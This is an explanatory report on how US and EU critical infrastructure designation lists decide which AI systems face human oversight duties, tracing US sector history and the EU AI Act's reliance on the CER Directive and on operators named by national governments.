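# How critical infrastructure designation decides which AI systems must have human oversight

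## What critical infrastructure designation is and how AI rules use it

Governments use the term "critical infrastructure" for systems and assets whose loss would seriously harm a country's security, economy, health or safety. The usual examples are electricity grids, water supply and telecommunications networks. Designation is the official act of listing something as critical infrastructure. Governments drew up the early lists to work out what an enemy might attack and whom to contact when something failed, not to regulate artificial intelligence.

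Since 2023, several AI rules have borrowed governments' lists of critical infrastructure. The clearest case is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which places its strictest requirements short of a ban on "high-risk" AI systems. On the European Commission's reading, an AI system that helps run a water works counts as high-risk under the critical infrastructure category only if, among other things, a national government has formally identified the water company as critical. That decision, made to protect services from threats such as floods and sabotage, therefore helps determine whether someone must be able to stop the AI.

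### The American definition

American law has used one main definition of critical infrastructure since October 2001, when Congress passed the Critical Infrastructures Protection Act as part of the USA PATRIOT Act. The definition, now in 42 U.S.C. 5195c, covers physical and virtual systems that the United States depends on so heavily that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on the country's security, its economic security, public health or safety, or several of these at once.

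The definition depends on how badly a loss would harm the country as a whole. It doesn't list industries, and neither the likelihood of a failure nor its cause matters. A burst water main that leaves one town without water for a week would be serious for the town but would probably fall short of "debilitating".

*Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, traces the idea of critical infrastructure to military theorists of the 1920s and 1930s who thought that bombing an enemy's industry might win a war cheaply. During the Second World War, Allied planners searched for the few plants whose loss would cripple the Axis economy. These plants were persistently hard to identify, and the Axis economy often absorbed the strikes that succeeded. In the late 1990s, American policymakers began a similar search within the United States. A 1998 directive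 from President Clinton confined the term to systems "essential to the minimum operations of the economy and government", and the 2001 wording followed.

The 2001 Act also made it national policy that disruptions to critical infrastructure should be rare, brief, manageable and confined to a small area. It called for government to pursue this goal in partnership with companies, since private firms own much of the infrastructure. Designation gave federal agencies a way to identify these firms, share threat information with them and offer help, but it mostly did not come with rules on how the firms ran their equipment.

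### Sectors, operators, assets and functions

Officials can put four different things on a list, and AI rules differ in which of them they borrow.

A sector is a whole branch of the economy. The United States has 16, though the list has changed over the years, and each has a lead federal body called a sector risk management agency. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency leads for water and the Treasury for finance. Sector designation is coarse and covers many assets whose individual loss would not debilitate the country. The 2019 edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* counted nearly 900,000 buildings and other constructed assets in the Government Facilities sector alone, including schools and national monuments. Owners mostly identify themselves as members of a sector, and the partnership activities that follow are voluntary.

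Designation can apply to an operator, meaning a company or public body. In April 2024 a US presidential memorandum, NSM-22, required the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to identify "Systemically Important Entities", organisations whose infrastructure could cause cascading national harm if it failed. The EU mainly designates operators. Its Critical Entities Resilience (CER) Directive, *Resilience of critical entities* (2022), gave each member state until 17 July 2026 to identify its critical entities. A critical entity must provide at least one essential service, such as drinking water supply, and must operate and have its infrastructure in that state. An incident must also be capable of significantly disrupting the service.

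Some rules use a threshold instead of a named list. CISA's proposed rule on reporting cyberattacks, issued in April 2024, would cover companies in a listed sector that exceed a set number of employees or amount of revenue. Each company would determine which sector it belongs to. CISA argued that attackers are more likely to target larger companies and that attacks on them would do more damage. Size is easy to check, but it is an imperfect measure of importance because a small company can be the only supplier of something a region needs.

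An asset is a single facility, such as a dam, a bridge or a substation. Asset counts have depended heavily on who reports them. According to the Congressional Research Service, the federal asset database held 160 entries in 2003 and 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. San Francisco had entered its entire light rail system as one asset, while New York City entered subway stations one by one. In 2007 Congress responded by ordering a separate, classified list of priority assets, and the department later ranked nominations by expected deaths, economic loss, length of mass evacuation and effect on national security. That list held 1,404 assets in May 2021, with 88 in the top tier. Some states stopped contributing, and CISA told government auditors that the results were of little use. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, still wants the agency to concentrate on the "crown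 jewels" whose disruption would do most harm, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*.

A function is an activity that has to continue whatever happens to any one facility. In 2019 CISA published 55 National Critical Functions, which GAO, the audit office of Congress, sorts into four groups: connect (nine functions), distribute (nine), manage (24) and supply (13). Supplying water is one of the 55 functions, and it can continue after a pumping station burns down if another station takes over the load. CISA uses the functions to trace how a failure in one sector spreads to others.

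A place on the priority asset list can move a facility up the queue for site inspections and grants, and can affect some criminal prosecutions, whereas a place in a sector brings contacts. In *The Invisible Backbone*, the advocacy group ARI, which wants the United States to designate AI as its own sector, complains that without that designation AI companies lack a coordination body, shared threat information, a map of the sector's assets and common protection standards. Even these benefits depend on the administration in office. The Department of Homeland Security disbanded the main council system for confidential talks with industry in early 2025, and CISA announced a replacement, ANCHOR-CI, only at the end of June 2026, as WaterISAC's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026) reported.

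### Why AI rules borrowed the lists

AI was a late addition to this system. An American executive order of October 2023, which the next administration revoked, required the sector risk management agencies to assess how AI might make their sectors more vulnerable to failure and attack. These agencies already knew the operators, but a 2024 workshop report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found well-established channels for sharing cybersecurity information and no counterpart for AI.

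The EU went further and wrote the borrowing into law. The AI Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from the CER Directive, so legislators did not have to decide again what counts as essential. The drawback is that people who compile a resilience list ask whose collapse would hurt the country, while someone deciding where an AI system needs supervision might ask who gets hurt if that system goes wrong. The collapse of a small water company can matter little to the country, even though a faulty AI system there could seriously harm people.

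The mismatch is smaller than it looks because the AI Act's aim in this area is also partly about scale. Its recital on critical infrastructure refers to danger to life and health "at large scale" and to appreciable disruption of ordinary social and economic life. A legislator with that aim has some reason to start with the operators whose failure would have wide effects, though this doesn't settle whether the lists contain the right operators.

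### Four conditions joined by "and"

A rule built on designation reaches an AI system only when four things are true at once. The EU version shows them most clearly:

1. The law lists the sector. Annex III of the AI Act, the part that lists high-risk uses, names critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The CER Directive's own list is longer.
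2. The operator counts, because a government has named it or because it exceeds a threshold. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), only AI used by an entity that a member state has identified under the CER Directive qualifies.
3. The AI system's function counts. It must be a safety component, which in the Act means a part that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The Commission's draft concentrates on direct physical protection and leaves out software that only informs staff or improves efficiency.
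4. The duty is in force. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the start for this class of systems to 2 December 2027, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

A system that fails any one of the four conditions is not covered, however dangerous it may be on the other three. The law firm McCann FitzGerald calls the result "a narrow gateway" in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. The draft guidelines are not binding, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). The second and third conditions could therefore still become looser or stricter without any change to the Act.

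Different people control each condition. Legislators choose the sectors and the start date, a ministry names the operators, and the company that builds the AI system describes its purpose. A system can fall outside the human oversight requirement without anyone having judged it safe.

If a town water works buys an AI system to control its pumps, the first condition holds, because Annex III includes the supply of water. The second holds if the government has identified the company that runs the works as a critical entity. The third depends on what the software is for. Software that stops a pump when rising pressure threatens to burst a main has a protective function, and the Commission gives an AI pressure sensor in a water network as an example of a covered system. Software that runs the pumps at night to save on electricity is an optimiser, and on the draft reading it probably falls outside,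 although it controls the same pumps. Even the protective version carries no high-risk duties in December 2026, because they start a year later. The same protective software at a smaller works would fail the second condition if the government had not named the operator, even though the hazard is the same.

Having a person supervise an AI system does not by itself exempt it from high-risk status, because the European Commission treats human oversight as a duty that follows from that status. AI built into certain regulated products, such as rail systems or cableways, can also be high-risk under product safety law, even if it does not meet the infrastructure test.

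### The people and the duties

The AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it in its own operations. In the example, the software company is the provider and the water company is the deployer. The second condition depends on the deployer's status and the third on the purpose the provider intends, so neither party determines the classification alone.

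Human oversight means arrangements that let named people monitor an AI system, understand it and step in, though they need not approve every action. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, distinguish four degrees of oversight for infrastructure. In the least strict, the AI acts within fixed safety limits without routine human involvement, as when it balances an electricity grid in milliseconds, too fast for people to help. In the second, a supervisor watches and can interrupt. In the third, which is stricter, the system cannot act without a person's approval. They recommend this for decisions such as restoring service after a failure. In the fourth, used in a crisis, people set the goals and limits and the AI works inside them. The AI Act does not forbid fully automated operation, but it does require a design that people can oversee. Sharma and Pursiainen also warn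 that stress and information overload degrade human judgement in a crisis, so having a person who can stop the system is only a partial safeguard.

An override is a person's ability to disregard, reverse or stop what an AI system does. A fallback plan sets out how to keep the service running safely after the system fails or someone switches it off. At the water works, the override might be a switch to manual control, and the fallback plan a crew that knows how to run the pumps by hand. An override is of little use without a fallback plan, because an operator who can stop the AI but cannot then supply the town has a strong reason to leave it running.

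A coverage gap is an AI system whose failure could disrupt an essential service but which no AI-specific oversight duty covers. The pressure controller in the next valley is a gap. So is the night-time optimiser if a bad schedule could empty the town's reservoir, even if ordinary water safety law still obliges the company to keep the supply going. Software that sorts the water company's customer complaints fails the third condition but is not a gap, because the water keeps flowing if it breaks.

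## How the United States chose its critical sectors, and which choices were contested

Congress defined critical infrastructure in 2001 but left the choice of sectors to the executive branch. Presidents had been choosing them since 1996. The number of sectors grew from eight to 18, then fell to 16 in 2013 and has not changed since.

### From eight sectors to eighteen, then sixteen

In July 1996 President Clinton signed Executive Order 13010, which named eight critical infrastructures: telecommunications, electrical power, gas and oil storage and transportation, banking and finance, transportation, water supply, emergency services, and continuity of government. Almost every other activity depends on these services. The list did not include factories or farms. The order's practical purpose was to set up a commission to study threats to the eight infrastructures. Officials at the time worried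 that outsiders could reach the computers that increasingly controlled physical equipment.

Two years later, Clinton acted on the commission's report with Presidential Decision Directive 63. It gave each sector a lead agency. Counted by agency, there were again eight sectors, but their boundaries had changed. For example, the Department of Energy took electricity together with oil and gas, and public health became its own sector. The directive aimed to remove significant vulnerabilities within five years, but progress was slow. According to the Congressional Research Service, a commission chartered by Congress found in December 2000 that the new centres for sharing threat information were "still embryonic" and that no national strategy existed.

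After the attacks of 11 September 2001, funding for infrastructure protection grew and so did the list of critical sectors. Budget officials had treated infrastructure protection as separate from counterterrorism, and less than 0.5% of the $2.6 billion requested for infrastructure protection for 2002 also counted as counterterrorism. The request for 2004 was $12.2 billion. A national strategy of February 2003 listed 11 sectors and five classes of "key assets", such as dams, nuclear power plants and national monuments. In December 2003 President George W. Bush's Homeland Security Presidential Directive 7, or HSPD-7, combined these into 17 sectors. The list now included food and agriculture, chemicals, the defence industry, postal services, and commercial facilities such as stadiums and shopping centres.

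By 2003, the reasons for inclusion had widened. The 1996 list consisted of services the country could not do without for long. Several of the 2003 additions were included because terrorists might attack them, whether or not anyone depended on them. Destroying a monument would not cut off anyone's water or electricity, but monuments qualified because HSPD-7 also aimed to protect public morale.

HSPD-7 told the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to consider whether more categories were needed, and in 2008 the department added critical manufacturing, bringing the total to 18. The new sector covered makers of metals, machinery, electrical equipment and transport equipment, whose products other sectors need for repairs and replacements. In February 2013, President Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 21 (PPD-21) cut the number to 16 without declaring anything less critical. It moved monuments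 into the government facilities sector and postal services into transportation.

| Year | Document | Sectors | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Executive Order 13010 | 8 | First list |
| 1998 | Presidential Decision Directive 63 | 8 | A lead agency for each sector |
| 2003 | HSPD-7 | 17 | Food, chemicals, dams, monuments and others join |
| 2008 | DHS decision under HSPD-7 | 18 | Critical manufacturing joins |
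| 2013 | PPD-21 | 16 | Two sectors merge into others |
| 2024 | NSM-22 | 16 | Same sectors, stronger emphasis on minimum requirements |

President Biden's NSM-22, the April 2024 memorandum that replaced PPD-21, kept all 16 critical sectors. According to WaterISAC's summary, it gave more weight to minimum security requirements because the administration thought voluntary cooperation had reached its limits.

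### The list since 2025

In practice, that policy lasted less than a year. In March 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14239, *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (White House, 2025), which directed the national security adviser to review NSM-22 and several related policies and recommend by 14 September 2025 what to revise, rescind or replace. Officials at CISA, the cybersecurity agency within DHS, told government auditors that the executive branch paused activities under NSM-22 during the review. GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026) reported that the review was still under way in June 2026 and that the memorandum was no longer on the White House's public website. Both were still true in August, according to a later GAO footnote highlighted in the Bureaucracy Times blog post *The Directive That Vanished While Everyone Kept Filing the Paperwork* (2026).

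The order also set aside "cognitive infrastructure" for a separate review tied to the president's policy on free speech. CISA's director had used the phrase in 2021 to mean the public's ability to agree on facts, in connection with the agency's work on false information. No president made this a sector, but it shows how far officials had begun to stretch the word "infrastructure", which the new administration rejected.

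It is still unclear what will replace NSM-22. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026), published in June, contains no list of sectors. It calls for fewer advisory bodies, clearer roles and revised risk assessments across infrastructure sectors, and it moves more responsibility to states, local governments and industry. It also declares that the "all-hazards" approach, under which agencies prepare for every kind of disruption, is no longer useful. It proposes instead to base spending on a ranking of realistic risks, recorded in a National Risk Register. A November release, the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026), put modernising federal systems first in a coordinated effort across agencies.

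CISA, the agency that looks after the list, has meanwhile shrunk. The administration's 2026 budget request would have cut its full-time positions from 3,294 to 2,324, and cut the programme that supports its role as lead agency for eight sectors from $99.7 million to $37.5 million. Congressional appropriators proposed smaller cuts. In October 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described a year-long schedule for reviewing what the agency can still do as it rebuilds after losing staff.

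The 16 sectors have survived all this, and GAO still listed them as federal policy in July 2026. They also have some protection from a change of directive, because the 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks defines the companies it can cover by reference to the sectors in PPD-21. Congress would have to amend that law to detach it from the 2013 list. If a president withdrew NSM-22, the coordinating policy would end, but the sectors would probably remain in at least one statute.

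### How a sector gets onto the list

There is no public process for applying to add a sector. Until 2021 a president could add one by directive, and PPD-21 let the Secretary of Homeland Security approve changes after consulting the president's homeland security adviser. The annual defence law for 2021 requires the secretary to evaluate the list at least every five years and recommend changes to the president, who has 180 days to accept or reject them and must explain the decision to Congress.

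Each new sector needs a lead agency, which assesses the sector's risks, brings companies and government bodies together, passes on threat information, and helps prepare for and respond to incidents. Leading a sector does not give an agency new power to regulate it. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, gets its authority over drinking water from water law, and would have it even if water were not a designated critical sector.

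The 2021 law also required CISA to propose a way of deciding what counts as a sector. CISA's report to Congress that November suggested four criteria, which ARI has since used to argue that AI should be a sector itself:

- **Coherence.** The candidate's parts belong together because they serve a shared function in the economy, government or wider society.
- **Severity.** Its disruption would do the kind of debilitating harm that the 2001 definition describes.
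- **A governance gap.** Existing regulations, policies and institutions do not adequately manage risks across the whole sector.
- **Benefit from coordination.** The sector would gain meaningfully from the councils and information sharing that designation brings.

These are sensible questions, but nobody asked them of the existing 16 sectors, some of which might fail the test that a new candidate must now pass. It would be hard to show that the commercial facilities sector, which includes hotels, shops and sports arenas, has a common function. It would also be hard to show a governance gap in financial services, since GAO counted 19 federal cybersecurity regulations specific to that sector.

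GAO found 117 federal cybersecurity regulations in force for private companies by June 2026, but the sector-specific ones covered only nine of the 16 critical sectors. The other seven were chemicals, commercial facilities, critical manufacturing, dams, emergency services, government facilities, and water. GAO cautions that its keyword search may have missed some rules, and a few regulations apply to every sector. Still, if weak regulation is a reason to designate a sector, designation has evidently not been enough to fix the problem in water, which has been on the list since 1996.

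It is hard to establish whether coordination helps. A 2013 study described by the Congressional Research Service found that fewer than half of the sectors had strong communities of participating companies, and that the strong ones usually had an active trade association and a specific threat to individual members. The food and agriculture sector's information-sharing centre closed in 2008 because too few companies used it, and did not reappear under that name until 2023. When auditors reviewed the lead agencies in 2023, only the Environmental Protection Agency had a procedure for tracking whether its efforts worked. Several agencies said they had little or no money set aside for the role. The government therefore has very little data from existing sectors with which to check a would-be sector's claim that coordination would help.

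### Election systems, January 2017

The most bitter argument over a designation was about election systems, which are smaller than a sector. In August 2016, after hackers had broken into the Democratic National Committee and probed state voter databases, Secretary of Homeland Security Jeh Johnson said publicly that the government should consider treating election systems as critical infrastructure. He then held a conference call with state election officials, and later told Congress that their reactions ranged from neutral to negative. He put off the decision until after the election. In the meantime he offered the states free security checks, and 33 of them accepted before polling day.

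On 6 January 2017, Johnson made election infrastructure a subsector of the government facilities sector. He was two weeks from leaving office, and intelligence agencies published their findings on Russian interference the same day. The designation covered polling places, storage sites, vote-counting centres, voter registration databases, voting machines and the systems that report results. It did not cover political parties or campaigns, although the best-known hack of 2016 had targeted a party.

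The states' first objection was constitutional. States run American elections, and although Congress can override their rules for federal contests, an executive department has no general power to do so. Months earlier, Brian Kemp, then Georgia's secretary of state, had accused the federal government of using security as a pretext for taking elections over. Other officials complained that DHS could not tell them clearly what the designation would require, what it would provide, or what would happen to the information they handed over. Officials also thought a national attack would be difficult because thousands of local offices run elections on different equipment, much of it offline. In February 2017 the National Association of Secretaries of State, whose members run elections in most states, passed a resolution opposing the designation.

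Johnson replied that the states had misunderstood the designation. He said it was not a federal takeover and that DHS would help only those who asked. It let the department give election offices priority for assistance and hold confidential discussions with them. In 2015 a group of governments at the United Nations, including the United States and Russia, had endorsed a norm against damaging one another's critical infrastructure in peacetime, and the designation also made clear to other governments that Washington thought the norm covered elections.

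For several years Johnson looked right. His successor, John Kelly, kept the designation. A coordinating council met that autumn, and an information-sharing centre for election offices followed in 2018. The designation led to no federal rules on voting machines. In February 2025 the association of state officials that had opposed the designation wrote to the new Secretary of Homeland Security to praise what came with it, including cybersecurity services, inspections of polling places and classified briefings.

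In March 2025, the administration cancelled federal funding for the election information-sharing centre, which removed much of what the states had come to value. That month, President Trump also relied on the designation in a separate order on elections. He told the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security to use the critical infrastructure law to keep non-citizens out of election administration for as long as election infrastructure remained designated, and instructed DHS to assess voting and registration systems connected to the internet. Assessing these systems falls far short of taking them over, but the order did use a voluntary label as a basis for federal instructions, as sceptics had feared in 2017.

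### Space, the sector that never arrived

Satellites have a stronger claim to be essential to the country than several current sectors. Power grids, mobile networks and stock exchanges use timing signals from GPS satellites to synchronise their equipment. In February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops crossed into Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on the Viasat satellite network. As a side effect, a German company could no longer monitor about 5,800 wind turbines remotely, though the turbines kept turning.

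In 2019 the space industry founded its own information-sharing centre, Space ISAC, and some of its members pressed for designation. Representatives Ted Lieu and Ken Calvert introduced a bill in 2021 to make space a critical infrastructure sector, and supporters introduced another in the next Congress, but neither passed. In 2023 former members and staff of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a panel that Congress had set up to devise a national cyber strategy, recommended designation with NASA as the lead agency. They argued mainly that responsibility for satellites was scattered, so nobody was looking at the risks to them as a whole.

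DHS's November 2021 review considered adding two sectors, space and the bioeconomy (industries built on biotechnology), but formally recommended neither. President Biden endorsed the review's recommendations, and NSM-22 kept the list at 16 sectors. Neither addition was explicitly rejected, so the reasons for leaving them out have to come largely from the wider debate.

The main objection to making space a critical infrastructure sector was that it would overlap with existing sectors. Satellite operators already belonged to the communications sector, satellite manufacturers to critical manufacturing or the defence industry, and GPS served transportation. A new sector would have drawn companies out of councils they already attended or put them in two at once. CISA preferred the cross-sector working group on space systems that it had formed in 2021. Some companies also suspected that designation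 would be a step towards regulation.

Choosing a lead agency would also have caused trouble. The Pentagon runs GPS, the Federal Communications Commission licenses satellite radio frequencies, the Federal Aviation Administration licenses launches, and the Commerce Department licenses private imaging of the Earth. NASA runs missions but doesn't regulate any of these activities. A president who designated space would have had to put one of these agencies in charge of the others' contacts with industry.

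Information technology and communications have been separate sectors since 2003, although the same companies often belong to both, and the dams sector overlaps with energy and water. Overlap is therefore a weaker objection to designating space than it appears. Space clearly meets the severity test in CISA's criteria, and the dispute is about whether existing arrangements already cover the risk. The working group was part of the argument that they do. But it relied on the council system for confidential talks, and when DHS ended that system in March 2025, this substitute for designation lost its legal basis, as did everything else under the system.

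### Picking out the operators that matter most

A sector is too large a unit for imposing real duties. Since 2012, American officials have repeatedly tried instead to identify the few hundred companies whose failure would hurt the country and treat them differently.

The first serious attempt, the Cybersecurity Act of 2012, would originally have had DHS designate the systems whose disruption could cause mass casualties, catastrophic economic damage or a severe loss of national security, and required their owners to meet security standards. The US Chamber of Commerce and most Senate Republicans objected to what they saw as regulation by an agency with little knowledge of each industry. The sponsors made the standards voluntary, but the bill still failed in August 2012, when it received 52 of the 60 Senate votes it needed to advance, and again in November.

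President Obama did what he could without Congress by issuing Executive Order 13636 on the same day as PPD-21. Section 9 gave DHS 150 days to identify infrastructure where a single cyber incident could reasonably cause catastrophic regional or national effects. DHS had to use consistent criteria, update the list every year, notify each owner confidentially and let owners ask it to reconsider. The order added no security duties for the companies on the list. It also barred DHS from listing commercial information technology products or consumer information technology services. On a plain reading, DHS could list a power company but not the general-purpose software the company ran on, including any AI it bought off the shelf.

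The list is secret. Senator Susan Collins told colleagues in 2015 that it held about 60 entities in five sectors, each of which could by itself cause $50 billion in economic damage, 2,500 deaths or a severe weakening of national defence. She wanted DHS to develop a strategy for protecting them. The Senate accepted her provision, but industry groups opposed it and the final law did not include it.

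In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission proposed that Congress define "systemically important critical infrastructure" in law, and that the companies in it accept security obligations in return for better intelligence, priority help and some protection from lawsuits. Representative John Katko introduced a version in 2021 that would have had CISA designate the companies and give them priority for its voluntary services. Representative Jim Langevin attached a more demanding version to the House's defence bill in 2022. Trade associations, notably those for banks, argued that their members already answered to strict regulators and would have to report the same things twice. The final defence law left the provision out, and Katko and Langevin both retired from Congress a few weeks later.

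NSM-22, a presidential memorandum, revived the idea by directing CISA to identify Systemically Important Entities. According to the Congressional Research Service, the list was meant to guide both federal help and "adequate risk management requirements", so it might have become the regulatory tool that Congress had refused to create. The pause in March 2025 came before that could be tested.

One reasonable objection to these lists, unrelated to lobbying, is that a short list will leave off some sites that turn out to matter. In January 2019, on the coldest day of the year, a fire broke out at a gas compressor station in rural Michigan. The governor had to use the emergency alert system to ask residents to turn down their heating, because the whole gas distribution system might otherwise have collapsed, and car factories shut down. The utility's own investigation found that the equipment had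 been properly maintained. To rank facilities by importance, someone has to work out such chains of events beforehand, and some states told auditors that they lacked the expertise to model them. This is a stronger argument for a longer list, or for rules based on hazard, than for having no list.

From 2007, DHS regulated chemical plants according to the dangerous substances they held and set binding security standards for those it judged high-risk. Congress let the programme's authority lapse in July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but an objection in the Senate blocked a vote there. Plant owners no longer had to meet the standards, although chemicals remained a designated sector.

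### What got sectors in and what kept them out

Most additions to the list followed a shock. The government drew up the first list out of fear of computer attacks, doubled it after the 2001 attacks, and added elections after Russian interference, within five months of Johnson first suggesting it publicly. Critical manufacturing is the exception, because officials added it quietly after looking for gaps. The Viasat attack was a shock for the space industry, but it happened in Europe, and satellites still have no sector seven years after the industry organised itself.

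The strength of the opposition only partly explains which designations succeeded. Most state officials who spoke up opposed the election designation, but Johnson made it anyway because he could act alone. Banks and the Chamber of Commerce opposed the lists of important operators and won because those proposals needed Congress. There are few cases, and the power to act alone can't be the whole explanation, since President Biden could have added space himself but didn't. He had reason to hesitate, because space overlapped with other sectors and had no obvious lead agency. In nearly all the cases, designation without duties went through quickly, while designation with duties stalled in Congress or, for chemical plants, expired there.

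The list of critical sectors grew easily because being on it placed few demands on companies. That becomes a problem when someone else attaches consequences to the list. In March 2020 CISA published guidance on which workers were essential to critical infrastructure, to help states decide who could go on working during the pandemic. The agency called the guidance advisory, but some states wrote it into their closure orders, which gave it legal force there. Businesses and local authorities were soon arguing over who was covered.

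## Which sectors and operators count under the EU AI Act

The EU deliberately tied AI duties to its own list of sectors, whereas the American states that wrote CISA's list into their closure orders were improvising in an emergency. Legislators set out the sectors in point 2 of Annex III to the AI Act and took the definition of "critical infrastructure" from the CER Directive. The Commission has since interpreted that definition to require that a national government has named the operator. The sectors are settled law, but this requirement appears only in draft guidelines and fits the wording of the law poorly.

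### Thirty services out of 64

Point 2 covers AI safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in supplying water, gas, heating and electricity. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2450* (2023) divides the CER Directive's eleven sectors into 64 essential services. Based on the Commission's description of the limits of each area in point 2, 30 of these services fall within it.

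| CER sector | Essential services | Inside point 2 | What point 2 leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 25 | 17 | Oil, hydrogen |
| Transport | 13 | 2 | Air, rail, shipping and ports, public transport |
| Banking | 2 | 0 | Everything |
| Financial market infrastructure | 2 | 0 | Everything |
| Health | 6 | 0 | Everything |
| Drinking water | 1 | 1 | Nothing |
| Waste water | 1 | 1 | Nothing |
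| Digital infrastructure | 9 | 9 | Nothing |
| Public administration | 1 | 0 | Everything |
| Space | 1 | 0 | Everything |
| Food | 3 | 0 | Everything |

The count is a poor guide to risk, because air traffic control and the purchase of natural gas each count as one service, but it does show where the omissions cluster. Point 2 leaves out eleven of the thirteen transport services, including rail signalling, ports and the control of shipping. The European Commission's *AI Act* web page gives "transport" as its example of critical infrastructure, although point 2 covers only roads in that sector. The EU also put satellite ground stations on its critical list, which the United States declined to do, but left them out of the AI rules.

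Some AI in the omitted sectors is high-risk by another route. Annex III has seven other areas, which cover uses such as credit scoring and handling emergency calls. Product safety law also makes some AI for civil aviation and rail high-risk, as McCann FitzGerald notes, but only in products that need an independent safety assessment before sale. The other areas of Annex III mostly concern harm to individuals. A bank's credit-scoring software is high-risk because it can wrongly refuse someone a loan, while the software that keeps the same bank's payments running is not on the list. An AI system that decides when to shut down an oil refinery is not listed either, and is high-risk only if product safety law makes it so.

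The Commission interprets some of the six areas broadly. It counts sewage collection and treatment as "supply of water" and district cooling as "heating". Digital infrastructure includes cloud services, data centres, internet exchange points, domain name services, and public telephone and data networks. Electricity includes market operators and energy storage as well as power stations and grids.

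For roads, the European Commission limits the area to road authorities and operators of intelligent transport systems, which use sensors and communications to manage traffic. Yet one of its examples of a covered system is a translation tool that contributes to the safety of public transport by helping drivers and control rooms understand each other. The CER Directive treats public transport as a separate subsector, and a bus company is not normally a road authority, so it is hard to see how the example meets the Commission's own test.

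The directive also excludes some operators regardless of their importance, including public bodies for which traffic management is "a non-essential part of their general activity". A town council that runs its own traffic lights among many other services is probably excluded. If so, its AI for adjusting traffic lights would not count as high-risk, even though the Commission lists that kind of AI as a high-risk system.

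### The negotiations, 2021 to 2024

The list in point 2 is older than the CER Directive, which now governs it. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, twenty months before the EU adopted that directive. At the time, the EU's directive on critical infrastructure, from 2008, covered only energy and transport. The proposal named road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but did not define critical infrastructure.

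The Council and the Parliament, which had to agree on the law, both wanted a longer list. The Council, which represents national governments, added critical digital infrastructure in its December 2022 position. In its June 2023 position, the Parliament accepted that addition and asked for "road, rail and air traffic", except where other EU law already regulated the systems. It also wanted AI in this area to count as high-risk if it posed a significant risk to the environment. The final text kept critical digital infrastructure and dropped rail and air.

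The Commission had started with the narrowest list, the Parliament had asked for the widest, and national governments were in between. The Parliament may have found rail and air easy to give up, since its own exception would already have removed much of the equipment that product safety law covers. The larger changes to the Act were in other areas, and *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, highlights the new chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

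Meanwhile, negotiators on the CER Directive were lengthening their own list. According to a Council of the EU summary, the 2022 compromise brought in certain food businesses and left the Commission to draw up the list of essential services later. The AI Act's negotiators did not expand point 2 to match, but they did add a definition of critical infrastructure that pointed to the new directive. So the sectors come from a 2021 proposal and the definition from a different law with a different purpose, which partly explains why lawyers now have to work out how they fit together.

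The Commission can add uses to Annex III without a new law, through a delegated act, a type of regulation that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. It has to show that the added use poses a risk comparable to those already listed. The Commission could add oil, hydrogen or rail signalling to point 2 this way.

### From the AI Act to a named operator

Article 3(62) of the AI Act gives "critical infrastructure" the meaning it has in the CER Directive. There, the term means any asset, facility, equipment, network or system, or part of one, "which is necessary for the provision of an essential service". An essential service is one that is crucial for vital social functions, economic activity, public health and safety, or the environment. These definitions cover things such as pumps and cables, and the services that depend on them, regardless of who owns them.

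The 2023 regulation on essential services pairs each service with a type of operator. For example, it pairs drinking water supply with "suppliers and distributors of water intended for human consumption". A service counts only if an operator of the listed type provides it. The Commission kept the descriptions general because countries differ in size, population density and geography, and it set no minimum size. Governments can add services to the list.

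The last step belongs to governments. Each had until 17 January 2026 to adopt a resilience strategy and assess its national risks, from accidents and natural disasters to terrorism. It then had until 17 July 2026 to name its critical entities. The decisive test is whether an incident would significantly disrupt an essential service, and the directive lists six things a government must weigh:

- how many people use the service
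- how far other sectors depend on it
- how badly and for how long an incident could affect the economy, the environment, public safety or health
- the operator's share of the market
- the area an incident could affect, with allowance for islands, remote regions and mountains
- whether anyone else could supply the service instead

The directive sets no weights and no common cut-off. A government may set its own thresholds, but it must then report them to the Commission, in aggregated form if it chooses. It must also report how many entities it has named for each sector and service. It must notify each operator within a month of naming it and review the list at least every four years. The naming rules do not require it to publish the list.

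Governments were slow to apply the directive. They had to write it into national law by October 2024, and that November the Commission opened proceedings against most of them for failing to do so. Delays in naming operators can also limit which AI systems count as high-risk. If only a named operator's AI can be high-risk, then in a country that has named no water companies, no AI system in the water supply qualifies under point 2, whatever it controls. The AI duties for these systems begin in December 2027, which gives late governments some time to catch up.

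The CER Directive exempts designated operators in the digital infrastructure sector from nearly all of its duties, because separate cybersecurity law covers them. Designating a data centre company therefore adds few duties under the directive, but on the Commission's reading it also makes the company's AI fire-alarm controller a high-risk system under the AI Act. An official who thinks of designation as a formality may not notice this effect.

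### The condition in the draft guidelines

The European Commission published its draft guidelines on high-risk AI on 19 May 2026, after missing an initial deadline in February (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). The condition for operators, set out in paragraph 190, is that a member state must have named the system's user as a critical entity. The paragraphs that follow repeat this condition for each of the six areas.

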